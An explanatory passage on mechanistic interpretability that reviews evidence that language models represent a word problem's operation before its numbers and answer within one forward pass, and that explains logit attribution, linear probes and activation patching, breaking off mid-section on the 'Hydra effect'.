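# Mechanistic evidence that language models abstract a problem before computing its answer in a single forward pass

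## A single forward pass and the claim about it

A large language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how such a program reaches its predictions by examining and changing the numbers inside it. Since 2025, researchers in this field have studied school word problems. They report that when a model has to answer such a problem immediately, a representation of the operation (such as addition) appears inside it first, followed by the numbers and then the result.

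The example throughout is a small problem: "Emma has 5 apples and buys 3 more. How many has she now?" The model must give the right answer, "8", straight away. Chatbots often answer questions like this by first writing a few lines of reasoning, called chain of thought (CoT). Direct prompting means asking for the answer with no written reasoning before it, which usually takes a firm instruction. In *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025) told their models to answer "directly WITHOUT showing the reasoning process" and to write a bare integer after four hash signs. The text then doesn't show how the model got from Emma's apples to "8", so finding out requires examining the model's internal computation.

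### From tokens to an answer

The program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words, numbers and punctuation marks. It then looks up each token's vector, a list of hundreds of numbers in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. These vectors go through a stack of layers. Llama-3 8B, an open model from Meta used in several of the studies, has 32 layers. A forward pass is one run of the whole input through all the layers.

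The usual way to picture a forward pass comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. (The transformer is the design on which these language models rest.) In their picture each token position has a residual stream, a vector that works as a running total. A layer has two parts, attention and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Each part reads the stream, calculates something from it and adds the result back in. For layer number $\ell$ that gives

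$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{attention}_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell$$

where $h_\ell$ is the stream after the layer. Attention moves information from one token position to another, while the MLP transforms what is already there at a single position. Because the layers only ever add, whatever one layer writes stays in the stream until a later layer writes something that cancels it.

Attention only carries information from earlier positions to later ones, so in Emma's problem the stream at "5" cannot contain anything about buying, since "buys" comes later. The stream at "3" can contain both numbers and the verb, but not the question. Only the last position before the answer, called the answer position, can draw on the whole problem. The model predicts the answer's first token from there, and most of the experiments examine the stream at that position. If the last token is a hash sign, the stream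 at layer 0 is just the vector for a hash sign (plus, in some models, a code for its place in the text), and everything about apples has to come in through attention. We can therefore ask in which layer the operation arrives, and in which layer the numbers do.

After the last layer the program rescales the stream and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, $W_U$, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. Every token gets a score, or logit, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. In the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), with $L$ for the last layer and LN for the rescaling, the probabilities are

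$$p = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{LN}(h_L))$$

If the model answers correctly, "8" has the highest score. Because the residual stream is a sum, the final score for "8" is, apart from the rescaling, also a sum, to which each attention and MLP component contributes, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) explains.

A forward pass outputs a set of probabilities for the next token. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. In chain of thought, forty tokens of reasoning take forty passes, and each pass can use the tokens generated before it. With direct prompting and a one-token answer, the model has to compute the answer in a single pass through its layers. Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) call this implicit reasoning in *Opening the Black Box*, a survey of work on multi-step reasoning, and describe the number of layers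 as its main bottleneck.

Experimenters keep the numbers small so that each answer fits in one token. If a model splits "1600" into two tokens, the first pass needs to produce only the first, and the model could do the rest of the calculation in the next pass. The standard tools for reading and replacing internal states also work on one predicted token at a time, a limit that Cheng and colleagues acknowledge. Their problems used no numbers above 50. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) chose sums whose operands (the numbers an operation works on) and result all lie between 0 and 1,000, because Llama-3 8B has a single token for each number in that range. Limiting only the operands does not guarantee a single-token answer, since 40 times 40 is 1,600. When a product takes more than one token, a measurement at the answer position can reach only the beginning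 of the answer.

### What the claim is

An abstraction here is an internal representation of the operation or relation a problem calls for, separate from its numbers and its story. The claim is that a representation of the operation appears at the answer position, and has a causal effect on the output, before the operands arrive there and before the result forms. "Before" means in a lower layer. In Emma's case, there should be a band of layers in which the stream at the answer position carries addition but not yet 5, 3 or 8. Cheng and colleagues, who named the pattern "abstract-then-compute", place that band at layers 13 and 14 of Llama-3 8B, with the numbers arriving in layers 15 and 16 and the calculation starting around layer 18. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (Qu and Gomes, 2026) divides the same process into four stages.

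Qu and Gomes trace the split between abstraction and computation to psychological accounts of how people solve word problems. In one of these accounts, by Kintsch and Greeno (1985), the solver turns the story into a "situation model", picks a plan and then carries out the calculation.

The claim requires both that the representation appears and that it has an effect. A trace of "+" could be present in the stream and do nothing. A researcher could test for an effect by replacing Emma's stream at layer 14 with the stream from a problem in which someone has 11 apples and eats 7. If that layer holds the operation and nothing else important, the model should subtract Emma's own numbers and answer "2". If it answers "4", the other problem's numbers were transferred with the operation, and the two were not separate at that layer.

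A "representation" here is a pattern in a vector that a measurement can detect. The experiments have no bearing on whether anything in the model resembles conscious planning. The claim also doesn't require an equation to be written out somewhere inside the model. Cheng and colleagues tracked the scores of individual tokens such as "+" and "add" from layer to layer, not whole expressions such as "5 + 3 =".

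The word "first" can also mislead. Layer 13 of 32 is about 40 per cent of the way through the model, and in the 80-layer model that Qu and Gomes studied, the stage that settles the operations ends at layer 36. The model has done a lot of computation by then, much of it at other positions. Cheng and colleagues describe attention around layer 13 as moving an operator that the model has already inferred. The layer number therefore shows when the operation reaches the answer position. It doesn't show where or when the model first interpreted "buys" as addition, which is probably harder to determine.

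### Rival explanations

A sceptic will say that the model has seen thousands of similar word problems in training and recalls how they go. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) is the usual reference for this view. It turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular collection of grade-school word problems, into templates, filled each template with 50 sets of new names and numbers, and tested 25 models on the results. Accuracy varied between versions that need the same steps, and it fell when only the numbers changed. The paper's hypothesis is that the models "attempt to replicate the reasoning steps observed in their training data".

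Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Recitation over Reasoning*, took the opposite approach, keeping nearly the same wording but changing the solution it requires. One original problem asks when two cars that start 300 km apart and drive toward each other will meet. In the altered version they drive in opposite directions, so they never meet. Across 158 pairs of text problems, OpenAI's o1 scored 86 out of 100 on the originals and 30 on the altered versions, while DeepSeek-R1 fell from 86 to 23. Telling the models that the problems were correct and should be taken literally helped only a little. *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems* (2025), a review from mathematics education, reaches a similar conclusion and adds that students are also very good at solving problems without making sense of them.

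These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and neither experiment forced an answer in a single pass, so the scores themselves are of little use here. The idea behind them does matter, and it has two versions. If the model has stored finished answers, such as "5 apples, 3 bought, 8", then no layer should represent addition without the numbers, and the claim is false. The model might instead have stored a solution template with gaps for the numbers, which is an abstraction in the sense above and would produce the same order of layers. Yan and colleagues barred their annotators from merely changing the numbers because models cope well with that. Evidence about order can therefore count against stored answers but not against stored templates. Testing for templates requires problems in which familiar wording calls for an unfamiliar operation, as with the two cars.

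Another possibility is that the model applies many small rules at once, without separate stages. Nikankin and colleagues found something like this in bare arithmetic. For prompts such as "226 − 68 =", many individual MLP neurons respond to a simple numerical pattern. One, for instance, becomes active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of answers in that range. No single neuron does the subtraction, but the weak effects of many neurons add up to give 158 the highest score. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics". If the same were true of Emma's problem, some neurons would respond to "buys", others to a pair of small numbers, and others to a total below ten, and the model would at no point represent the operation on its own.

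That conclusion goes too far, though, because the prompts in this study contain the operator sign, so the evidence concerns what a model does once it has been given the operation. About 45 per cent of the neurons that mattered for any one operator were unique to it, which seems to fit fairly well with the operation being settled before the heuristics are applied. The final calculation could consist of a bag of heuristics, and this would contradict the claim only if heuristics also determined the choice of operation.

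The last rival explanation is that the model computes the sum before it reaches the answer position. It has all it needs once it has read "buys 3 more", so the stream at "more" could already hold an 8. The answer position would then only have to copy the 8, and neither the operation nor the operands would need to appear there. Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025) observed a model working this way in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*. They trained a 12-layer GPT-2, a small and old design, from scratch on chains of additions and subtractions such as "a=1+4, d=5−a, c=1+d". They replaced internal states and found that each partial result formed at the end of its own step, and that the next step used it in higher layers. When they blocked attention to anything before the current step, the model could no longer solve the problems at all. They contrast this with a model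 that gathers all the information first and then computes, which is close to what Cheng and colleagues describe.

But this was a small model trained solely on formulas, and it worked step by step only when the premises followed the order of the calculation. When trained on shuffled premises, it instead chained the numbers together, a shortcut that works for addition but fails when a variable has to be subtracted.

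For large general-purpose models, the best hint comes from *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2024). They trained simple classifiers to read the values of variables from the internal states of nine models, on problems such as "A=1+B, B=2+3; A=?". In Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, the best classifier got B right about half the time while the model was still reading the problem, and A only 18 per cent of the time. Once the model was writing out its reasoning, both figures were at or near 100 per cent. So these models mostly do not store partial results as they read, or not in a form that a simple classifier can find. Half the time is still well above guessing among ten digits, though, and "2+3" is the kind of sum Emma's problem contains. The prompts also included worked examples of written reasoning, so the models could delay the calculation until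 they wrote their own. Direct prompting removes that option, and the open question is then whether the 5 and the 3 reach the answer position as separate numbers or already combined into an 8.

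## Reading intermediate states with vocabulary projections and probes

To find out whether the 5 and the 3 reach the answer position as separate numbers, a researcher has to extract readable information from a vector with thousands of entries. Logit attribution and linear probes do this without altering the forward pass. Logit attribution scores the vector against the tokens in the model's vocabulary. A linear probe is a small classifier trained on many such vectors to recognise a chosen property, such as the operation.

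### Logit attribution

Logit attribution takes the rescaling and the multiplication by $W_U$ that normally follow the last layer and applies them to a vector from the middle of the model, as though the remaining layers added nothing. Other names for it are vocabulary projection and "logit lens", the term that a writer known as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. Cheng and colleagues write the score of a token $t$ as

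$$\text{logit}(t) = \langle W_U[t], \text{LN}(h) \rangle$$

Here $h$ is the intermediate state and $W_U[t]$ is the token's row of the output matrix. The angle brackets stand for an inner product, which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. Suppose the stream had just four entries, which were (1, 1, −1, −1) after rescaling. If the row for "+" is (2, 1, 0, −1), the score is 2 + 1 + 0 + 1 = 4. If the row for "8" is (1, 0, 2, −1), the score is 1 + 0 − 2 + 1 = 0. The projection therefore ranks "+" above "8" for this state.

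In Emma's problem, the researcher would do this at the answer position after every layer and track the scores of a few tokens. If the claim holds, the scores should look something like those in the table below. The scores are invented, but the layers are those that Cheng and colleagues report for Llama-3 8B.

| After layer | "+" | "−" | "5" | "3" | "8" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
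| 14 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 16 | 6 | 2 | 7 | 7 | 2 |
| 18 | 5 | 2 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| last | 2 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 15 |

At layer 10, no token stands out. By layer 14, "+" has risen but the numbers haven't, as expected if the model abstracts the problem before computing the answer. "5" and "3" rise at layer 16, and "8" is climbing by layer 18. If the model had instead finished the sum at an earlier position and copied the result over, "8" could rise without "5" and "3" rising at all.

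The "−" column is for comparison. If "+" rose just as much when Emma eats apples as when she buys them, this would show only that the model is dealing with arithmetic of some kind. Cheng and colleagues therefore compared "+" with "−" in addition and subtraction problems, and the gap between the two opened at about the layers where they say the abstraction occurs.

They also took readings at four points in every layer: the attention output, the MLP output, and the whole stream after each of these is added. A high score for "+" in the stream at layer 20 may be left over from layer 14, whereas the output of a single attention or MLP component contains only what that component added. If "+" scores high in the attention output of layer 14 and low in the MLP output, attention probably brought it from another position. If "8" first appears in an MLP output, the MLP probably produced it at that position.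 However, the rescaling gives every vector about the same length, so a weak output and a strong one can get the same score unless the researcher rescales both by the length of the whole stream.

### Where the projection misleads

Logit attribution works only if a direction in the stream means the same thing in the middle of the model as at the end. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found that it often does not. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the projection gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top token in more than half the layers was often the one the model had just read, which in Emma's case might be a hash sign. The projection also systematically favoured some tokens, with a bias of 4 or 5 bits in most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B. For comparison, the final predictions of Pythia 160M and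 the much larger Pythia 12B differ by 0.0068 bits on the same measure.

Their remedy, the tuned lens, first translates each layer's stream into the format of the last layer. The translator for layer $\ell$ consists of a matrix $A_\ell$ and a vector $b_\ell$:

$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

Training adjusts both to bring the output as close as possible to the model's own final predictions. This reduced the bias considerably and made the readings more accurate. Belrose and colleagues also erased the directions in the stream that mattered most to the lens. In Pythia 410M, these were largely the directions that also mattered to the model's output, with a rank correlation of 0.89 at layer 18.

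For word problems, however, the tuned lens probably can't simply replace the plain projection, which Cheng and colleagues use. The tuned lens is trained to match the final prediction, which in Emma's problem is "8", not "+", so a translator could discard the trace of the operation as irrelevant to the next token. With the plain projection, a clear rise of "+" at layer 13 that occurs only in addition problems is hard to explain by a mismatch of formats, which would more likely produce noise, but the absence of "+" at layer 8 shows very little.

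Vocabulary projections can give a very misleading picture of the order in which a model computes. In *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) gave the 44-layer GPT-NeoX-20B bare sums such as "Please calculate 306 + 136 =" and projected the residual stream after every attention and MLP component. For sums with numbers below 100, the correct result was the top token from around layers 32 to 34, while "+" became consistently readable only at layer 36. If these readings showed the order of computation, the model would be calculating the result before picking the operation.

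That can't be right, and an intervention on the larger sums confirms it. There "+" became readable at layer 37. Yet when the researchers replaced the attention output at layer 14 with the one from the matching subtraction, the probability of the correct sum fell by more than 30 per cent. Information about the operator was evidently affecting the result more than twenty layers before the projection picked it up. (The researchers listed only tokens that were very probable in over 80 per cent of prompts, so a fainter "+" may have been there earlier.)

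The projection also failed to show some operands. GPT-NeoX-20B got 79 per cent of the larger additions right, which requires using both numbers, but in 64 per cent of cases only one of the two ever appeared as the top token. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that the model takes one number as an explicit argument and holds the other in a more implicit form. The projection could equally be unable to detect one of them.

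Even a clean measurement of "+" is only indirect evidence of the operation, because "+" is a text token that stands in for it. Its score might rise because the model is likely to write "5 + 3 = 8" instead of just the answer. The rise that Cheng and colleagues found for words such as "add" is more convincing, because those words would not fit into that expression. A two-step problem, such as one that requires computing a + b − c, has no single token to track.

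### Linear probes

A linear probe does not depend on the vocabulary. To build one for the operation, a researcher could write 1,000 word problems, half of them additions and half subtractions, run them through the model and save the stream at the answer position after each layer. Every saved vector gets the label "addition" or "subtraction". The probe for a given layer is a list of weights $w$ and a constant $b$, and it predicts addition whenever

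$$w \cdot h + b > 0$$

The researcher trains the probe's weights on, say, 800 of the problems, leaving the model unchanged, and then counts how often the probe is right on the other 200. Llama-3 8B would need 32 probes, one per layer, which together give a curve of accuracy by layer. Qu and Gomes present such curves for Llama-3.3-70B.

High accuracy on those 200 problems may not show that the stream encodes the operation. Suppose the 1,000 problems come from 20 templates, each filled in with 50 sets of names and numbers. In one template, somebody has apples and buys more. In another, somebody finds seashells and the tide washes some away. With a random split, nearly every template appears in both the training and test sets. The probe can then learn which operation goes with each topic, such as addition with apples and subtraction with seashells. It would score close to 100 per cent even if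 the stream contained only the topic.

A template-disjoint split prevents this: train on 16 templates and test on the other 4. Memorised facts about apples don't help the probe with library books, so accuracy should drop to about 50 per cent unless the stream contains something that the addition templates have in common. That could still be a single word. If "more" occurs in every addition problem, the probe may just be detecting "more". A question like "How many more apples has Emma than Tom?", which requires subtraction, would expose this. Careful template design also helps. Cheng and colleagues wrote theirs in closely matched pairs, so the seashell story also has a version where the person finds more shells the next day, and the topic no longer reveals the operation.

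Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a different check. They worked on parts of speech, where a probe can score well by memorising words. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that learns to label "walk" a verb whatever its role in the sentence. In a control task, each word in the vocabulary gets one random label wherever it occurs, so a probe can do well only by memorising. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

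A linear probe on ELMo, an older language model, predicted real parts of speech with 97.2 per cent accuracy and the random labels with 71.2 per cent, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3 per cent on the real task and 92.8 per cent on the random labels. Its selectivity was 4.5, so its high accuracy is much weaker evidence about what ELMo encodes.

For the word problems, the researcher would toss a coin for each of the 20 templates and give all 50 of its problems the resulting label. If the probe scores 98 per cent on these labels with a random split, the same score on the real operations is no evidence that the stream represents addition.

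Layers can rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy, which matters for claims about the order of computation. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent) but clearly more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). They think the first layer's accuracy may be higher because a probe can identify words more easily there.

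*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that control tasks are a rather trivial comparison, because a lookup table can solve them without learning any parameters. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), accuracy on the random labels dropped substantially when the probes read a model with random weights, so the control depends on the model's representations as well as on the probe. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, still presents high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property. It seems safer to use selectivity to flag possible memorisation than to measure what a layer represents. For word problems, a more direct test for memorisation is to train and test the probe on separate sets of templates.

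### Probing for the structure of a problem

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, probed a 12-layer GPT-2 that they had trained from scratch on synthetic word problems alone, so they knew all of its training data. Each problem states, in shuffled order, how up to 28 quantities depend on one another (such as the number of backpacks in each film studio and the number of film studios in each school) and asks for one of them. Some of the quantities are irrelevant to the question. The arithmetic is modulo 23, so numbers wrap round to 0 after 22, which keeps calculation easy. The hardest training problems have at least 90 trillion solution templates, far too many for a model of about 100 million parameters to store, and no template appears in both the training and test problems.

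The researchers looked for two properties before the model had written any of its solution: whether a given quantity is necessary for the answer, and whether one quantity depends on another, directly or through intermediate steps. For the second, they cut the text off before the question.

The necessity probe was right 99.8 per cent of the time for problems with 15 operations, the most in the model's training data, and 94.7 per cent for problems with 23. In the harder set, its accuracy fell from 99.6 per cent at 21 operations, again the training maximum, to 95.5 per cent at 32. Raw accuracy would be misleading for dependency, because always answering "no" is right 83 per cent of the time. Ye and colleagues therefore also scored the true and false cases separately, and the probe got at least 98.5 per cent right in both. As a baseline, they ran the same probes on a model with random weights,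 and they report higher accuracy on the trained model.

To specify which quantity the probe should judge, the researchers appended the quantity's name to the problem, let the frozen model process the text, and read the last layer at the end of the name. They also trained a small adjustment to the input vectors alongside the classifier, so this was not an ordinary linear probe. This setup makes it harder to tell when the model works out what is necessary. It may do so by the end of the question, as the researchers conclude, or only once it processes the name, but in either case it needs no written steps.

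The model's solutions support their conclusion. The model almost never calculates a quantity it doesn't need, so it must have some way of picking out the necessary ones as it writes. It did write some superfluous steps when the researchers swapped in a new question, but the probe had usually misclassified those quantities as necessary too, getting only about 17 to 49 per cent of them right. In a 20-layer version of the model, the probe was accurate at lower layers for quantities close to the question, but only at higher layers for more distant ones, up to eight steps away. This would fit a model that traces the dependencies back from the question through successive layers.

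But this model then writes its solution out, one quantity per sentence, so the experiment tests planning before a chain of thought rather than answering in a single pass. Knowing that A depends on B and C also does not determine whether to add or subtract them. The results do not show that structure comes before calculation, either. Ye and colleagues trained their value probe to output "unknown" for every quantity the model had not yet written down, so it could not reveal whether the model had already calculated one internally.

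### Decodable is not the same as used

The probe for dependencies did about as well on quantities that were irrelevant to the question as on relevant ones. Ye and colleagues see this as a skill the model learned without needing it. The result also clearly shows that a probe can decode information the solution does not require. Even if a probe identified the operation at layer 14 with 99 per cent accuracy, the model might calculate Emma's apples from a different representation of the problem and not use the one the probe found.

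A probe can also miss information that the stream contains. Suppose two entries of the stream have the same sign when the problem calls for addition and opposite signs when it calls for subtraction. No weighted sum of the two separates the cases, so a linear probe would do no better than guessing, although an MLP in the next layer could easily tell them apart. A more flexible probe would find the pattern but, as Hewitt and Liang's figures show, would also memorise more easily. To test whether the model uses what a probe finds, a researcher has to intervene on the state, for example by activation patching, the method used to swap Emma's stream at layer 14.

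## Changing intermediate states with activation patching

Activation patching replaces an intermediate state in one run of the model with the corresponding state from another run and measures how the output changes. Researchers also call the method causal tracing or interchange intervention, and its details vary considerably between studies.

### Three runs and a score

The method needs two problems. Let the clean problem be "Emma has 5 apples and buys 3. How many has she now?" (answer 8), and let the corrupted problem have "eats" in place of "buys" (answer 2). "Corrupted" is only the customary name, since there is nothing wrong with the second problem. Cheng and colleagues proceed roughly like this:

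1. Run the model on the clean problem and store its intermediate states.
2. Run it on the corrupted problem and record the scores of the possible answers.
3. Run it on the corrupted problem again, but overwrite the state at one layer and one token position with the stored clean state. The remaining layers then carry on from the altered state.
4. Compare the scores of the two answers across the runs.

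They repeat the last two steps separately for the attention output, the MLP output and the whole-layer output of each layer, always at the answer position. Llama-3 8B has 32 layers, so this takes 96 patched runs per pair of problems.

The comparison uses the logit difference, which is the score of the clean answer minus the score of the corrupted one:

$$\text{LD} = \text{logit}(\text{"8"}) - \text{logit}(\text{"2"})$$

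The patching effect expresses the change in LD as a fraction of the gap between the clean and the corrupted run:

$$e = \frac{\text{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

With invented scores, a patch might give these results:

| Run | "8" | "2" | LD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15 | 11 | +4 |
| Corrupted | 7 | 13 | −6 |
| Patched | 10 | 11 | −1 |

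The patch has moved LD by 5 of the 10 needed to return it to its clean value, so the effect is 0.5. The model still answers "2" because LD is still negative. An effect of 0 means that LD didn't move, and 1 means that it returned to its clean value. The effect can also be below 0 or above 1. Cheng and colleagues calculate the effect for each pair and average the results.

One reason to use a difference is that it cancels out the contribution of any part of the model that raises the scores of all numbers equally. However, a patch can also produce an effect without moving the model towards 8. If the patch had left "8" at 7 and lowered "2" from 13 to 8, LD would again be −1 and the effect 0.5. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust the logit difference more than any other single measure, but they warn that a patch that simply damages the model can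 produce this result. The corrupted run strongly favours the wrong answer, so almost any damage will lower that answer's score. They recommend also checking the two scores separately.

Measuring the effect of a patch in probabilities instead of logits distorts the results. An increase of 2 in a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. A probability also can't fall below zero, and *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) shows that this can hide the effect of an attention head, one of several that work in parallel in each layer. The paper tested GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which should end in "Mary". Researchers had already mapped the heads that matter for this task, and one of them lowers the score of the right name. In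 the corrupted runs, however, the right name had an average probability of only 0.03, so the head could barely lower it further. Its effect was −0.022, too small to stand out from the other heads. Zhang and Nanda did detect it in the same experiment when they used the logit difference.

### Choosing the pair

Patching reveals only states that differ between the two problems, so the choice of pair determines what the experiment measures. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" locates the part of the model that processes the landmark, while patching from an Italian translation locates the part that stores the language.

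For word problems, Cheng and colleagues use two kinds of pairs. To find the operation, they keep the numbers and change the verb, for example from "buys" to "eats". Both runs contain a 5 and a 3, so the patch can't transfer a difference in the operands. To find the operands, they keep the operation and change the numbers. One problem might add 5 and 3 and the other 11 and 7, so LD is the score of "8" minus the score of "18".

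Neither kind isolates its target completely. With "buys" and "eats", the answer changes along with the operation, so patching any later state that already holds the 8 will also have a large effect. The layer where the effect begins to rise may point to the operation. Even there, the patch might transfer something closer to the verb than to addition, which later layers then turn into addition. Taking the clean state from a different story that uses another verb for the same operation would help rule this out.

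The pair with different numbers is also ambiguous on its own. The 5, the 3 and the 8 all differ from their counterparts in the other run, so a rising effect at layer 15 could mean that the operands have reached the answer position as separate numbers or that their finished sum has. Cross-prompt patching, between problems that differ in both operation and numbers, can better separate these possibilities because each combination of operation and operands can have its own answer.

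Activation patching can't reveal features that the two problems share. If the residual stream at layer 10 already encodes that the text calls for some kind of arithmetic, it does so for both "buys" and "eats", so the patch will show no effect. Cheng and colleagues suspect that the earlier layers encode such general features of operators.

The choice of words to change matters even within one task. In the sentences about John and Mary, Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John" with "Mary", so that the correct ending became "John". By patching single heads, they found at most one of the three heads known to copy the correct name to the last position. When they instead corrupted the first "John" and "Mary", they found all three with nearly every variant of the method. A head that shows no effect with one pair of prompts may handle information that is the same in both.

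Patching at positions inside the question also requires both problems to have the same number of tokens. Otherwise, the state for "apples" could end up at the position of a number. This is why Emma now buys "3" and not "3 more".

### Which state to replace

Patching the whole residual stream at the answer position after layer 14 replaces everything this position has gathered so far. The other positions still hold the states of the corrupted problem. Attention in layers 15 and above still reads from them and may bring in more information about eating. Whole-stream patches therefore show whether the answer position already has enough information to determine the answer, and their effect tends to grow with depth.

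Replacing only the attention output of layer 14 is a much smaller change, because it leaves the contributions of all lower layers in place. If several layers each bring in part of the operation, patching any one of them may have little effect. An MLP patch likewise replaces only what the MLP in one layer added at this position. As with logit attribution, a peak for attention suggests that information is arriving at this position, and a peak for the MLP suggests calculation.

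Attention patches could also help show whether the operands arrive separately. Suppose a researcher takes the attention outputs of layers 15 and 16 from "5 apples, buys 3" and patches them into "11 apples, eats 7". If these outputs carry only the two operands, the model should subtract them, and its answer should move towards 2. If they carry a finished sum, the answer should move towards 8.

Another option is to replace the stream at all tokens of the question but not at the answer position. Below the first layer this is the same as swapping the question, so the effect is exactly 1. At higher layers the effect falls, because the answer position has already collected information about the corrupted problem, which the patch doesn't remove. The layers where it falls show when the answer position stops depending on the stream at the question's tokens. Replacing the stream at every position,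 including the answer position, would be uninformative, because the rest of the run would be identical to the clean run and the effect would be 1 at every layer.

Some researchers patch several adjacent layers at once. Zhang and Nanda tested this on factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, patching MLP outputs in windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers. The highest effect was 1.4 to 1.75 times the peak from patching the layers one at a time and adding up the effects. The layers in a window may do together what none can do alone, and the patch also blocks corrupted information from passing between them. A window's result therefore applies to the whole window, not to its middle layer.

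Path patching is even more targeted because it replaces a component's output only in the input to one chosen later component. With ordinary patching, every later layer receives the altered state, so the researcher can't tell whether attention at layer 14, for example, affects the answer directly or through the MLP at layer 18. Heimersheim and Nanda advise patching the whole residual stream first, then smaller components, and using path patching last.

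### Restoring an answer and breaking it

So far the patches have put clean states into a corrupted run. If one of them brings back the "8", the patched state was sufficient to restore that answer. A researcher can also do the reverse and put a corrupted state into the clean run. If the "8" disappears, the clean state was necessary to maintain it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two experiments aren't mirror images, and they show why with a made-up circuit in which components A and B feed the output:

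| The output requires | Clean A into the corrupted run | Corrupted A into the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| both A and B | no effect, because B is still corrupted | the answer breaks |
| either A or B | the answer returns | no effect, because B is still clean |

Even if patching a state at layer 14 has an effect near 1, that state may not contain everything the answer requires, because the corrupted run supplies whatever the two problems have in common. With "buys" and "eats", the corrupted run already has the right numbers, so restoring the operation alone can bring back the answer. If the clean problem were 5 + 3 and the corrupted one 11 − 7, restoring the operation alone would not bring back the 8, because the operands would still be 11 and 7.

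Restoring a clean state can also miss earlier steps. If the researcher restores the stream at layer 18, the 8 may return even though layers 13 to 16 remain corrupted, because the restored state was computed from clean versions of those layers. Heimersheim and Nanda say that such a patch finds a cross-section of the circuit. To find the other parts, the researcher has to break them one by one.

Studies don't always distinguish sufficiency from necessity. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these techniques for people without a technical background, explains that a shift towards the source prompt's answer shows sufficiency, which is correct for restoring patches. It adds that if the output doesn't change, the relevant information was somewhere else. This doesn't follow, because the state might hold half of what the answer requires. *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations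 in LLMs* (2025) instead treats a component as necessary if a patch lowers the probability of one interpretation of an idiom. Here, too, the lack of an effect proves little, since a second component may supply the same information.

Zhang and Nanda tested only restoring patches and left the comparison with breaking patches to later work. Cheng and colleagues also define their effect in terms of restoring the clean answer, so their scores are direct evidence that a state can supply the operation, but not that the model needs that state. Because both of Emma's problems are ordinary ones, it is easy to test whether the model needs it by putting the "eats" state into the "buys" run and checking whether the model still answers 8.

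### States the model would never produce

All this assumes that the patched model still works more or less normally. One early way of corrupting a prompt makes this doubtful, because it gives the model input that no text would produce. It keeps the words the same but adds random noise to the vectors of the key tokens, typically with three times the standard deviation of the token vectors themselves.

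Zhang and Nanda compared corrupting prompts with noise and corrupting them by replacing words. On factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, noise produced a clear peak in the effect of MLP patches around layer 16. With replaced words, the peak was two to five times lower and barely visible. To look for the cause, they examined the heads that copy the right name in the sentences about John and Mary. In clean runs, these heads gave the right name 0.58 of their attention on average. Under noise, they gave 0.26 to one name and 0.21 to the other, so the noise had disrupted the mechanism as well as removing information. Restoring the heads that normally direct their attention recovered the full logit difference after a word was replaced, but only about half of it under noise.

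Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative, and noise doesn't always exaggerate. For certain arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, replacing words gave a sharper result than adding noise. Still, their advice to use real alternative prompts is sound, and pairs such as "buys" and "eats" follow it. Ablations that set a state to zero have the same problem as noise, because zero has no special meaning in the model.

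Using real prompts doesn't remove the problem entirely, because the patched run combines states from different texts. At layer 14, the answer position may represent addition while the other positions still represent a story about eating, a combination that no single problem would produce. An effect of 0.5 could therefore mean that the patched state carries half of the relevant information, or that it carries all of it but conflicts with what later layers bring in.

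### Later layers that compensate

A model can also recover from a breaking patch. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested a 32-layer language model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family on 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced the output of one layer's attention or MLP at the last position with its output on other prompts. They compared each later layer's direct contribution to the score of the model's original answer before and after the change.

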